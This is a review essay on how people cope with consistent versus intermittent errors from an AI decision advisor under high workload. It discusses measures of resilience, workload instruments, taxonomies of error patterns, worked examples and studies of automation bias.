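# How people cope with consistent and intermittent errors from an AI advisor under high workload

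## The question and how resilience is measured

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated drone search in which an operator has 2.5 seconds to classify an object on the ground. An AI has already classified the object and marked it with a colored frame, red for a target and blue for a non-target. The operator, who knows that the AI makes mistakes, has to press one of two buttons before the frame disappears. This kind of AI is an advisor, meaning that it recommends or labels and a person makes the final decision. A radiologist reading a scan that software has already flagged is in a similar position but has more time.

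An advisor's reliability is the share of cases it gets right, but two equally reliable advisors can have quite different error patterns. One might mislabel every vehicle parked under trees, a fault that an operator could learn. The other might mislabel just as many objects with no visible pattern. Which kind of error do people cope with better, and does the answer change when they are busy?

Consistent errors could plausibly be either easier or harder to cope with than intermittent ones. People can learn a consistent error and work around it, but until they do, it misleads them every time. Intermittent errors give them no pattern to learn, though they may keep people alert. Learning a pattern also takes attention, which busy people have little of, so high workload could cancel any advantage of consistent errors.

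No published experiment appears to have compared the two patterns, with a modern AI advisor, at more than one level of workload. Baker and colleagues suggest the comparison as a follow-up, under high workload only, and *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) repeats the suggestion. Older studies of automation tested parts of the question, often under other names and with several different meanings of "consistent" errors. Their partial answers depend heavily on the task and how people were scored.

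### Supervising a machine and taking its advice

Much of the older research had people supervise a machine that did a job by itself. Typically, the participant steers a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitors the engine gauges, and has to notice when the system misses a fault. If the participant does nothing, the machine's output stands. With an advisor, nothing happens until the person decides, and the person can usually see the case they are deciding on. The drone operator, for example, sees the object and the coloured frame in the same place.

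These arrangements fail in different ways. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs, warns that AI which carries out a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, leaves people most "out of the loop", no longer aware enough of what is going on to take over. The review also describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation gives better results while it works but may give worse ones when it fails. AI that supports decisions, according to the review, may help if people can easily understand the basis for a recommendation, but the recommendation may also bias their decision.

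If an error pattern makes supervisors look at the gauges more often, that suggests they are supervising better. It is weaker evidence about how people use an advisor, because a drone operator is already looking at the object and has the separate problem of deciding whether to overrule the label. Still, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both arrangements and concluded that overlapping attentional processes underlie the failures in each. A result from supervision is therefore a reasonable first guess about advice until someone runs the experiment with an advisor.

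### Errors, attitudes and behaviour

Researchers divide the mistakes people make with automated help into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system did not flag a problem, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. The distinction suits alarms, which are silent most of the time, better than it suits the drone advisor. A blue frame around a real target is explicit wrong advice, but the operator who accepts it still misses something, as in an error of omission. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, add delayed responses to these failures.

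Automation bias leads to both kinds of error, following automated advice over contrary evidence and missing what the system did not flag. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, it affects experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. Telling operators that the AI is imperfect, as Baker and colleagues did, is therefore a weak safeguard.

By the usual definition, as Merritt and colleagues summarise it, a person monitoring an automated system is complacent if they check it less often than some proper standard requires and performance suffers as a result. That standard is hard to set. If a system fails once in a thousand cases and the person has other urgent work, checking it rarely may be sensible, and a missed failure is then bad luck more than complacency. Some researchers infer complacency only when a failure has gone unnoticed, which Merritt and colleagues find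 somewhat circular because it defines the cause by its supposed effect. The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they should, but someone must then work out the optimal rate.

Eye tracking can measure attention only partially. Merritt and colleagues cite work in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the relevant part of the screen. They also cite two attempts to fix this by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, both of which failed. Apparently, people can have a display in front of them and still attend to something else.

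Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system, whereas reliance is behaviour, what the person does with the advice. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, called over-reliance "misuse" and listed workload, reliability and consistency among the things that affect monitoring. A trust questionnaire may not predict reliance under high workload, because a busy operator who distrusts the AI may still accept its label for lack of time to check. Merritt and colleagues make a similar point about monitoring, and their survey of 475 people gives it modest support. Attitudes towards monitoring predicted how often respondents said they would check a system, even after accounting for their general propensity to trust machines. The situations were imagined, however, and people may check less than they say they would.

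### Four measures and a baseline

Resilience here means how little performance falls below the unaided level when advice is wrong, and how fast it recovers. The most direct measure is wrong-advice accuracy, which is how often the person decides correctly on the cases where the advisor is mistaken. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, as an invented example shows. The advisor is right on 90 of 100 cases. A person working alone would get 80% right, both among the cases the advisor gets right and among those it gets wrong.

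| | Correct when advice is right (90 cases) | Correct when advice is wrong (10 cases) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Following every recommendation | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Using the advice but still checking | 82 | 8 | 90 |

Both people with the advisor score 90% and beat the person working alone, even though one of them has stopped making decisions. The drone study found a similar gap in practice. In the dark, individual operators averaged about 84.5% over all trials but 43.5% on the trials where the AI was wrong.

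Baker and colleagues compare the team's 43.5% accuracy on these trials with chance, which is 50% for a two-way choice. That shows the wrong marker pulled people towards the wrong answer, but chance is not what operators would have scored without a marker. The wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 36.5 percentage points if they could classify 80% of the same objects unaided, but by only 11.5 if the darkness had already brought them down to 55%. The unaided baseline also has to come from the same cases, or equally hard ones, because an AI may well go wrong on the objects that people find difficult.

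High wrong-advice accuracy is not enough by itself either. Someone who ignores the advisor entirely will score 8 out of 10 on the wrong-advice cases above but lose all the benefit of the advice on the other 90. An experiment therefore needs to report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. It also needs enough wrong-advice cases to measure accuracy on them, which is difficult when the advisor makes few errors. With ten such cases per person, a single decision changes that person's score by ten percentage points. The experimenter can add more errors, but that makes the advisor less reliable and gives people good reason to treat it differently.

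In supervision experiments, the usual measure is the detection rate, the share of the system's failures that the person notices. Here too, whether people appear resilient can depend on the baseline. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, which suggests resilience, but still caught fewer than people who did the task by hand.

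Response time can reveal checking that accuracy scores miss. A person who takes longer when the advice conflicts with what they see is probably checking, even if they end up giving in. How long a supervisor takes to step in may matter as much as whether they do. Under a deadline, though, a slow answer becomes an error. The drone task counted any answer after the frame disappeared as a miss, so an operator who was still weighing the evidence at 2.6 seconds got no credit for doubting the AI.

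Recovery is the least standardised of the four. It is measured by counting how many cases pass after an error before a person's performance returns to its earlier level. The measure should track performance rather than trust, because regaining trust is not always the right response. If an advisor has developed a lasting fault, quickly believing it again shows poor resilience, and a person who keeps doubting it may be making good decisions. But someone who rejects the next twenty correct recommendations after a single slip has recovered badly. The unaided baseline is useful here too, since people get tired or improve with practice over a long session whatever the advisor does.

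### Three ways to make someone busy

One definition of workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and time. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed the literature and found no definition that everyone accepts. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite that survey's count of 68 definitions. One of the simpler ones is the time a task requires divided by the time available. If judging an object takes two seconds and the operator has 2.5, the ratio is 0.8. If the deadline shortens to 1.6 seconds, the ratio rises to 1.25, and the operator no longer has enough time to finish.

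Experimenters raise workload mainly by adding tasks, applying time pressure through deadlines or a faster flow of events, or making the thing people are judging harder to perceive. These methods affect a person with an advisor differently, but papers often give them the same label because all three tend to make performance worse.

An added task leaves the evidence unchanged but reduces the attention available to use it, by an amount that depends on the task. According to multiple resource theory, which Babaei and colleagues summarise, two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resources, so a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them. A second visual task should therefore impair a drone operator's performance more than a spoken one. Time pressure also leaves the evidence unchanged but gives people less time to examine it.

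Darkness removes some of the evidence, so the operator should rely more on the AI. Suppose the AI is right on 85% of objects, the operator alone is right on 90% in daylight, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The operator is right and the AI wrong on 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of objects, and the reverse is true on 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5%, so the operator should usually overrule the AI when they disagree. If darkness reduces the operator's own accuracy to 70%, the figures become 10.5% and 25.5%, and the operator should usually defer. Wrong-advice accuracy will then fall, partly because the operator is right to defer more often. The same fall under an added task would be more worrying, because the evidence against the AI's advice would still be visible.

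Baker and colleagues raised workload by halving the light level and lowering the sun, and took slower and less accurate responses as confirmation that demand had gone up. But according to *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* (2021), such measures are reliable only when there are no "data limits", features of the stimulus that restrict performance. Darkness is one such limit, because people do worse in it partly because they can see less, even when they have attention to spare.

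### Measuring how busy they are

The most common instrument is a workload questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland built it from the results of 16 experiments and published it in 1988 in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*. People rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. In the original version, they also pick the more relevant scale from each of the 15 possible pairs. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers now skip the weights. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) found 29 studies that compared the two versions. The unweighted version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded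 that "you can take your pick".

A task that one study treats as high workload can score lower than a task that another treats as low. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* (2024) reviews experiments with a standard set of simulated flight tasks that people perform at the same time. Across 19 articles, the easy versions averaged 25.3 on the NASA-TLX and the hard ones 62.8, but the easy versions ranged from 10 to 56 and the hard ones from 45 to 77. Hart thought a useful "redline", a score above which workload is too high, was still a long way off, though pooling the hundreds of existing studies might help to find one.

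A second method is to measure spare capacity by giving people a small secondary task, such as responding to an occasional signal, and timing their responses. This can reveal strain in someone who is keeping up performance on the main task by trying harder, though it also adds to the load being measured. Researchers can also record physiological measures, including heart rate, brain activity, blood flow and eye movements, without stopping the task to ask questions.

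*The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) tested whether these methods all measure one quantity, in which case they should rise and fall together. In the study, 150 people operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle while their workload was measured with a questionnaire and five kinds of physiological recording. The individual measures were reliable and several responded to changes in the task, but the analysis found no general workload factor behind them. Some measures distinguished one task from two, while others were better at telling two single tasks apart. A single signal can also be ambiguous. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (2026) cites a study of the video game Pong in which players' pupils widened most at moderate difficulty, so a smaller pupil could mean either an easier game or a harder one.

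Workload ratings also do not reliably track performance. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) reviewed ten results from attention-demanding tasks and found the expected link between higher overall NASA-TLX scores and poorer performance in only four. Babaei and colleagues, citing earlier work by Howard and colleagues, note that people cope differently with an additional task than with a harder version of the same task, so equal increases in the ratings may not reflect comparable changes.

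The questionnaire has a further problem when it is used to compare error patterns. People rate their frustration and their own success on two of its six scales, and a faulty advisor can plausibly affect both. If people give higher scores after working with an erratic AI, they may have been busier or just annoyed. A secondary task would help separate the two, provided the experimenter also ran it without an advisor.

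## What "consistent" and "intermittent" can mean

Baker and colleagues use the terms "consistent errors" and "intermittent or varied performance" when they suggest a follow-up study, but they define neither. Even their own AI is hard to classify, because they call its wrong cues systematic but it gave correct cues on other trials.

Other authors use these words differently. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), which looks back on a programme to make AI explainable, suggests that a "simpler, more consistent, and less capable AI" may make a better teammate. Here "consistent" describes an AI whose failures people can learn to predict. The measurement vocabulary of the JCGM, an international committee on metrology, defines a systematic error as one that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", so an error that comes and goes on a schedule is still systematic.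 The terms may be unsettled because, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes, little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

### Five contrasts

Most of these meanings can be expressed in terms of P(error | t, k), the probability that the advisor is wrong at time t on a case of kind k, such as a vehicle parked under trees.

An advisor has a constant error rate if its probability of error, averaged over all kinds of case, is the same in every period. The rate is alternating if that average switches between higher and lower values. An advisor that is wrong on 20% of cases in every ten minutes has a constant rate. One that is wrong on 5% for ten minutes, then on 35% for the next ten, and so on, has an alternating rate with the same overall average. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) made this kind of comparison in a flight simulation in *Performance consequences of automation-induced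 'complacency'*. The reliability of an automated monitoring system either stayed at one level, low or high, or alternated every ten minutes.

A constant error rate does not make individual errors predictable. If an advisor errs at random with a one-in-five chance on each case, its error rate is constant, but nobody can tell which case it will get wrong next.

The size of errors matters only when the advisor gives a number or a grade, since a yes-or-no label is either right or wrong. For numbers and grades, the relevant probability is the chance that the advisor misses by more than a given amount. Errors can all be the same size or vary. Suppose an advisor estimates the weight of parcels and gets 20 of them wrong. It could be 5 kg out on each, or 1 kg out on 19 of them and 81 kg out on the last, and the total error would be 100 kg either way. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types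 in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) compared small, continuous inaccuracies with rare, large ones. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, because it also changes how often errors occur.

Within a period, errors are clustered if the advisor is more likely to be wrong straight after an error than it is on average, and spaced if it is less likely. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) complained that earlier studies reported only an average error rate and left out when the errors happened. He gave the example of two hypothetical systems, both 70% reliable over ten events, whose errors fell at different points. In his own experiment, the errors came throughout the session, in its first half or in its second half. Errors that all fall in one half are clustered if the whole session is one period, but they are a change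 in error rate if each half is a separate period. Similarly, a run of 20 errors can be described as a cluster within an hour's work or as a 20-case period with an error rate of 100%.

Rule-governed errors are more likely in some kinds of case than in others, and the person can recognise those kinds before deciding. Irregular errors are equally likely in every kind of case the person can recognise. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe such a rule with two numbers, the probability of error outside the error-prone class of cases and the probability inside it. An advisor with the pair (0, 1) is always wrong inside the class and never outside it. They also tested the less clear-cut pairs (0, 0.85), (0, 0.7) and (0.15, 0.85).

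Errors that follow a rule may still seem intermittent to the user. Bansal and colleagues point out that cases which differ for the AI may look identical to its user, who then cannot see why it sometimes fails. A rule can also be exact and visible but too complicated to work out in practice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* describes a game-playing AI that failed whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Prior expectations probably matter too. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Both patterns follow a rule, but failing on complex diagrams is closer to what people expect. To interpret their results, Anthis and colleagues distinguish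 how well a tool's failures fit the user's expectations from how certain the user is about where it fails.

Finally, errors are one-directional if they all push the decision the same way. A grading advisor might always mark too low. If there are only two possible answers, one-directional errors occur only when the true answer is one of them, so an advisor might miss targets but never raise a false alarm. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared two aids that were both 60% reliable, one biased towards false alerts and the other towards misses. One-directional errors differ from errors confined to a recognisable kind of case because the person cannot see the true answer in advance. They also differ from the errors Bansal and colleagues call "one-sided", which occur only within a recognisable kind of case but may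 push the decision either way.

These contrasts can vary separately. An advisor that makes exactly four errors in every 20 cases has a constant error rate, but the four errors can come in a row or with several correct labels between them. They can involve only vehicles under trees or any kind of object, and they can all be missed targets or a mix of misses and other errors. The patterns can also coincide. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the AI was wrong only on samples with 60% dark and 40% light cells, so its errors followed a rule and were all in the same direction.

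A consistent error can look erratic. If an advisor always mislabels vehicles under trees, its error rate will rise when the drone flies over woodland and fall when it flies over open fields. An operator watching only the error rate would think the advisor had become erratic, although P(error | t, k) had not changed for any kind of case.

### The same 20 errors in different places

Holding the number of errors constant makes it easiest to see how much these differences could matter. In this example, the advisor is right on 80 of 100 cases, close to the 78% accuracy that Baker and colleagues gave the faster of the two AIs in their second drone experiment. The person working alone is right on 75% of cases of every kind. Each case has two possible answers, and for now the person either follows the advice or ignores it.

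Suppose first that all 20 errors fall in a class of 20 cases that the person can recognise. If the person follows the advice on the other 80 cases and decides alone on those 20, they get 80 + 15 = 95 right.

If the errors are irregular and the person cannot tell when to doubt the advice, the best policy is to always follow it, which gives 80. Someone who instead decides alone on a random half of the cases averages 77.5. People do seem to do something similar. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, the average participant using a simulated face-recognition system was less accurate than the system alone, because participants failed to correct its rare errors and overturned some of its correct decisions.

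The 15-point gap between 80 and 95 comes entirely from knowing when to stop following the advisor. Even with irregular errors, the person's own judgement would be right on 15 of the 20 cases where the advice is wrong. But if the person and the advisor make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 35 cases, and the advisor is right on 20 of them. A person who can't tell which cases are which therefore does best by always following the advisor, which gives a score of 80. Someone with a good sense of their own certainty could get some of those 15 right as well.

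Most real rules are less exact than this. If the 20 errors all fall within a larger class of n cases, a person who decides alone in that class and follows the advisor elsewhere gets 100 − 0.25n cases right. For a class of 40, that is 90 correct. For a class of 80, it is no better than following the advisor on every case, because the advisor is then wrong on a quarter of the class, as often as the person.

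| Where the 20 errors fall | What the person does | Right when advice is right (80 cases) | Right when advice is wrong (20 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | Always follows | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Anywhere | Always decides alone | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| In a recognisable class of 20 | Decides alone in the class, follows elsewhere | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| In a recognisable class of 40 | Decides alone in the class, follows elsewhere | 75 | 15 | 90 |
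| On missed targets only | Follows "target" labels, decides alone on the others | 65 | 15 | 80 |

The last row, for one-directional errors, assumes 40 targets and 60 non-targets, the proportions in the first drone study. If all the errors are missed targets, the advisor labels 20 objects as targets, all correctly, and 80 as non-targets, of which 20 are wrong. The person can safely accept every "target" label, but the "non-target" class has 80 objects, the size at which deciding alone stops helping. This person therefore knows which labels may be wrong, but that doesn't improve their score. Knowing the direction of the errors would help someone who was better than 75% on those 80 objects, or who overruled the label only when they felt sure.

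Errors outside the class make a rule much less useful. If Bansal and colleagues' pair (0.15, 0.85) applied here, the class would contain only about seven cases and six of the errors, and the other 14 errors could be anywhere outside it. A person who knew the rule perfectly would score about 84.

All these totals also assume the person is as accurate inside the class as outside it. If vehicles under trees are hard for people as well, and the person gets only half of them right, the 95 in the example falls to 90. The totals also leave out the correct decisions lost while the person learns the rule. A person who follows the first five wrong recommendations before working out the rule loses 3.75 correct decisions on average.

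### One run of errors

The 20 errors could also come one after another in the middle of the session, with correct advice before and after. The person follows the advisor until they notice the fault, then decides alone until some time after the advice is correct again. If they take d cases to notice the fault and, once the errors end, r cases to trust the advisor again, the expected score is 95 − 0.75d − 0.25r.

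With d = 5 and r = 10, that comes to 88.75. The person gets none of the first five wrong-advice cases right and about 11 of the next 15, so wrong-advice accuracy is 56%. They then lose 2.5 correct decisions by continuing to distrust the advisor for ten cases after its advice is correct again. Each case of delay in noticing the errors loses three times as many correct decisions as each case of delay in returning to the advice, because following wrong advice lowers the chance of being right by 75 percentage points, while ignoring correct advice lowers it by 25. Someone who takes 15 cases to notice and 15 to return scores 80, the same as if they had never doubted the advisor.

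The same caution can be harmful when errors are spaced out. Suppose at least two correct recommendations follow every error, and the person reacts to each error by deciding alone on the next two cases. They then follow all 20 wrong recommendations and ignore 40 correct ones. They score 70, which is worse than working without an advisor. If the errors came on exactly every fifth case and the person noticed, they could decide alone on just those cases and score 95.

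### An advisor that is always wrong

If an advisor chooses between two answers and is wrong on all 100 cases, its reliability is zero, but a person who knows this can reverse every answer and get all 100 right. An advisor that is right on 20% of cases is similarly as informative as one that is right on 80%, provided the person knows which it is. If the two answers are equally common, an advisor is useless when it is right half the time whatever the true answer. With three possible answers, an advisor that is always wrong is less helpful, because ruling out its answer still leaves two.

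An advisor that is always wrong doesn't fit the definitions above well. Its error rate is constant, as expected, but its errors are neither clustered nor spaced, since the chance of an error after an error is 100%, the same as the average. The errors also go in both directions. They count as irregular because the probability of error is the same for every kind of case, even though they are perfectly predictable. The definitions describe how a given number of errors is arranged, and when every case is an error, only one arrangement is possible. The definitions are useful for comparing equally reliable advisors that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

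In the earlier example, a person who knows the rule can treat the class where the advice is always wrong like the always-wrong advisor, reversing the labels there to score 100 instead of 95. In the wider class of 40, where the advice is wrong only half the time, reversing gets 20 cases right and deciding alone gets 30. With these numbers, reversing is better than deciding alone only if the advisor is wrong on more than 75% of the class.

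Reversing is riskier in a run of errors, because a person who keeps reversing after the advisor has recovered is wrong every time. The score becomes 100 − d − r. With the delays of five and ten cases used above, that is 85, compared with 88.75 for deciding alone. Not all experiments allow reversing. In the game that Bansal and colleagues used, people could only accept a recommendation or press a button that worked out the answer for them.

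### What people need to see to find the pattern

Without feedback, people can still compare the advice with their own judgement. In the example, the person disagrees with a quarter of the correct advice and three-quarters of the wrong advice. If all the errors are on vehicles under trees, the person will disagree with the advice on 75% of those vehicles and 25% of everything else, which is a strong hint about where the errors are. If the errors are irregular, the person will disagree on 35% of every kind of object and learn nothing about which kinds the advisor gets wrong.

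This evidence has two weaknesses. The advice may sway people before they form their own view, so that they disagree less often than they should. Disagreement also doesn't establish who is wrong. A person who disagrees with 75% of an advisor's labels may have an advisor that is always wrong, or may be bad at the task and have an advisor that is always right. Settling this requires confirmed answers, which the JCGM calls reference values. Baker and colleagues mention no such answers when they describe the first drone task, where a confidence rating followed each response.

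A person can follow the error rate with only a running score, but they need many cases, because an advisor with a constant 20% error rate will usually make between two and six errors in 20 cases by chance. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people checked an aid that looked for scratches on smartphone screens. Participants pressed a button if they thought the aid had become less reliable. When it started at 90% reliability, the drop had to be about 9.7 percentage points for half the participants to report it within 40 cases, and about 4.6 points for half to report it within 100.

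For an aid that started at 75%, the threshold after 100 cases was lower, about 2.5 points. That may reflect a greater readiness to press the button more than sharper perception. Under the fitted model, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a decline when there had been none, compared with 9% for the more reliable aid. The declines were also lasting and no larger than 10 points. People should notice a run in which every recommendation is wrong much sooner, though the five-case delay in the example is only an assumption.

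People need prompt feedback to adapt to clustered errors. If the correct answers arrive ten cases late, the person in the example takes 15 cases to notice the run of errors and 20 to trust the advisor again, and their score falls from 88.75 to 78.75. Even an accurate summary at the end of the day would come far too late for them to adjust.

To learn a rule, people have to connect each outcome with its case, which a running score doesn't let them do. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' game received feedback after every choice. Anthis and colleagues showed people each prompt with the diagram it produced, and ordered the diagrams roughly from easiest to hardest or the reverse to make patterns easier to detect. Cases in real work are seldom ordered so helpfully. To learn the size of errors, people also need the true value, because knowing that an estimate was wrong doesn't tell them by how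 much.

One-directional errors can stay hidden if people check only one kind of advice. A team that later inspects only the objects the advisor marked as targets will find any false alarms but no missed targets. In the example with 20 missed targets, the team would find that the advisor had been right 20 times out of 20.

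## How workload changes the checking of advice

In the 100-case example, people could decide alone as often as they liked without neglecting anything else. A nurse with six other patients can't, because nobody is watching those patients while the nurse checks an AI's assessment of the seventh. Checking advice uses attention that could go to other tasks. Someone with nothing else to do gives up almost nothing by checking, but the loss grows with every task that is waiting, even if the advice is no more likely to be wrong.

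Researchers have explained over-reliance as a trade-off of this kind before. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises one account, in which people engage with an AI's explanations depending on how difficult the task seems and what they stand to gain.

### A rule for when to check

As an illustration, suppose a person checks a piece of advice when

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance, as they see it, that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking would catch the error, L is the cost of a missed error and C is the cost of checking. Real people don't do this sum, but it helps to show what workload could change.

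The advisor is again wrong on 20 of 100 cases. A check catches 75% of errors, and the person loses 10 points for each missed error. They also lose 1 point for each check when workload is low and 3 when it is high. We assume for now that checking never leads the person to reject correct advice.

Someone who suspects every case equally puts the chance of an error in each at p = 0.2, so they expect to gain 0.2 × 0.75 × 10 = 1.5 points from each check. They therefore check everything when workload is low and nothing when it is high. If all 20 errors instead fall in a class of 20 cases that the person can recognise, they expect to gain 7.5 points from each check inside the class and nothing from checking other cases. They therefore check the same 20 cases whether workload is low or high.

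| Workload | What the person suspects | Cases checked | Errors caught | Points lost to checking | Points lost to missed errors | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Every case equally | 100 | 15 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Low | The right 20 cases | 20 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| High | Every case equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| High | The right 20 cases | 20 | 15 | 60 | 50 | 110 |

At low workload, the two people catch the same number of errors, although one does five times as much checking, so an experiment that measured only wrong-advice accuracy would find no difference between them. At high workload, one catches 15 errors and the other catches none. If each check meant giving up more than 7.5 points, neither would check, and they would again catch the same number. On these assumptions, knowing where the errors are helps wrong-advice accuracy most when people are busy but not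 overwhelmed. An experiment that tested only one level of workload could easily miss this.

The person doesn't need to know exactly which cases the AI gets wrong. If they know only that the 20 errors fall within a larger class of cases, checking the whole class at 3 points a case is still worthwhile as long as it has fewer than 50 cases.

The example makes checking look better than it is, because a check can also lead someone to reject correct advice. In the earlier example, the person disagreed with a quarter of the correct recommendations. If each wrong rejection loses 10 points, someone who suspects every case equally loses an average of 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 = 2 points per check from wrong rejections. That is more than the 1.5 points they gain, so they shouldn't check even if checking took no time or effort. Someone who checks only the 20 cases where the advice is wrong avoids this loss, because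 they never check correct advice.

### Worse checks and outdated estimates

Workload could also reduce d, the chance that a check catches the error. Suppose a hurried check catches 40% of errors. A person who knows which cases to suspect gains 4 points from each check and gives up 3 to make it, so they keep checking, but they catch only 8 of the 20 errors. A person who suspects every case equally gains only 0.8 points per check, which is less than they give up even under low workload, so they would stop checking. Researchers can't tell from wrong-advice accuracy alone whether a person checked badly or didn't check, so they also need to record what people examined.

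Being busy might also prevent people from updating p. Someone who believes the advisor is 98% reliable expects to gain 0.15 points from a check, so they have no reason to check. If the real error rate is 20%, they need to notice errors to find out, and people who don't check notice few.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, argue that estimates can get stuck in either direction. They describe a submarine technician who sees so many harmless security alerts that they come to regard the display as noise and no longer change their mind when it shows something new. Conklin and colleagues argue that chronic overload pushes such operators either to abandon the display or to approve whatever it shows. They propose a design but report no experiment. Their main empirical claim, which they call a hypothesis, is that data from the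 vessel can predict when human review gets worse.

### Do busy people check less?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from a simulated prescribing system that logged what people looked up. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 senior medical students lists of medicines to prescribe for fictional patients. One medicine in each list was dangerous for that patient. The software either warned about it, was switched off, or gave wrong advice by missing the dangerous medicine and raising a false alarm about a safe one. Students could look up every medicine in a built-in reference and were told always to do so.

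To make the task more demanding, Lyell and colleagues lengthened the list of medicines from three to eight and added detail about the patient. In other scenarios, they interrupted students with a dose calculation that required them to remember three pieces of information. Neither change made wrong advice more harmful. In the short scenarios, students missed the dangerous medicine 79.2% of the time when given wrong advice and 45.8% of the time with the software off. The corresponding rates were 79.3% and 54.8% in the interrupted scenarios, and 75% and 48.3% in the long ones.

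Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed the logs from the uninterrupted scenarios. Students looked up the dangerous medicine in 47.1% of scenarios with the software off, 44.2% when it gave a correct warning, and only 15.4% when it was on but missed the danger. They apparently relied on the software's warnings to decide what to check, so they rarely checked the medicine that most needed it. The longer lists made little difference. When the software missed the danger, 17.5% of students looked up the medicine in the short scenarios and 13.3% in the long ones, a gap that could easily be chance.

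*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports that students who used the reference spent 33.6% of their time on it in the short scenarios and 19.5% in the long ones. The median long scenario took about twice as long as the median short one, so students read for roughly a minute in both cases, but in the long scenarios that minute had to cover eight medicines instead of three.

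The lack of a deadline may explain why the extra work did so little damage. A student with a longer list could take longer, so each check became only slightly more burdensome, if at all. Deadlines seem to reduce checking. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an earlier experiment in which people with an automated aid searched medical X-rays less when under more time pressure.

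Students who opened the reference also didn't always see the problem. Among those who looked up the dangerous medicine after the software had missed it, 45.9% still prescribed it, compared with 82.8% of those who hadn't looked. Students chose whether to look, so part of that gap may be because more careful students were more likely to do so.

### Workload that rises and falls

Another approach is to let workload vary naturally and ask people about it as they work. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, did this with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. Over three half-hour sessions, the students accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them on and watched for pairs of aircraft that would come too close. Automation dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the other six. For half the students,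 it changed an aircraft's altitude by itself, while for the rest it highlighted pairs that might conflict and left the decision to them, which is much closer to what an advisor does.

Every three minutes, the students rated their workload from 1 to 10. For each point a student's rating rose above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed. This figure comes from a logistic model, so it presumably refers to odds, which would mean that a student who normally resolved 70% of the missed conflicts would resolve about 57% when their rating was one point above average. The estimate was 2.02 for the students with highlighting and 1.51 for those with full automation, but allowing for a difference between the groups did not improve the model.

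In an earlier experiment with 102 students, all using full automation, Griffiths and colleagues had found no effect of workload. They point out that students in the later study reported being busier, which may have made an effect easier to detect. The later result is also a correlation, so a difficult stretch of traffic could have raised the students' workload ratings and made the conflict harder to see. Since the study did not record where students looked, it can't show whether they checked less or checked badly.

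Students were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict the automation missed for each point that their trust in it rose above their own average. This doesn't fit the checking rule well, because students should have caught fewer conflicts if trust simply lowered p. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may have reflected a better sense of what the automation would and wouldn't do.

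### Harder cases and shorter looks

There is better evidence that people rely more on advice when they are less able to judge the case themselves. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students had two seconds to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. An avatar above the shape suggested an answer, which was right either 82% or 50% of the time. In the first of two experiments, each with 36 students, accuracy was 8 percentage points lower after wrong suggestions than after right ones for difficult shapes, and 4 points lower for easy ones.

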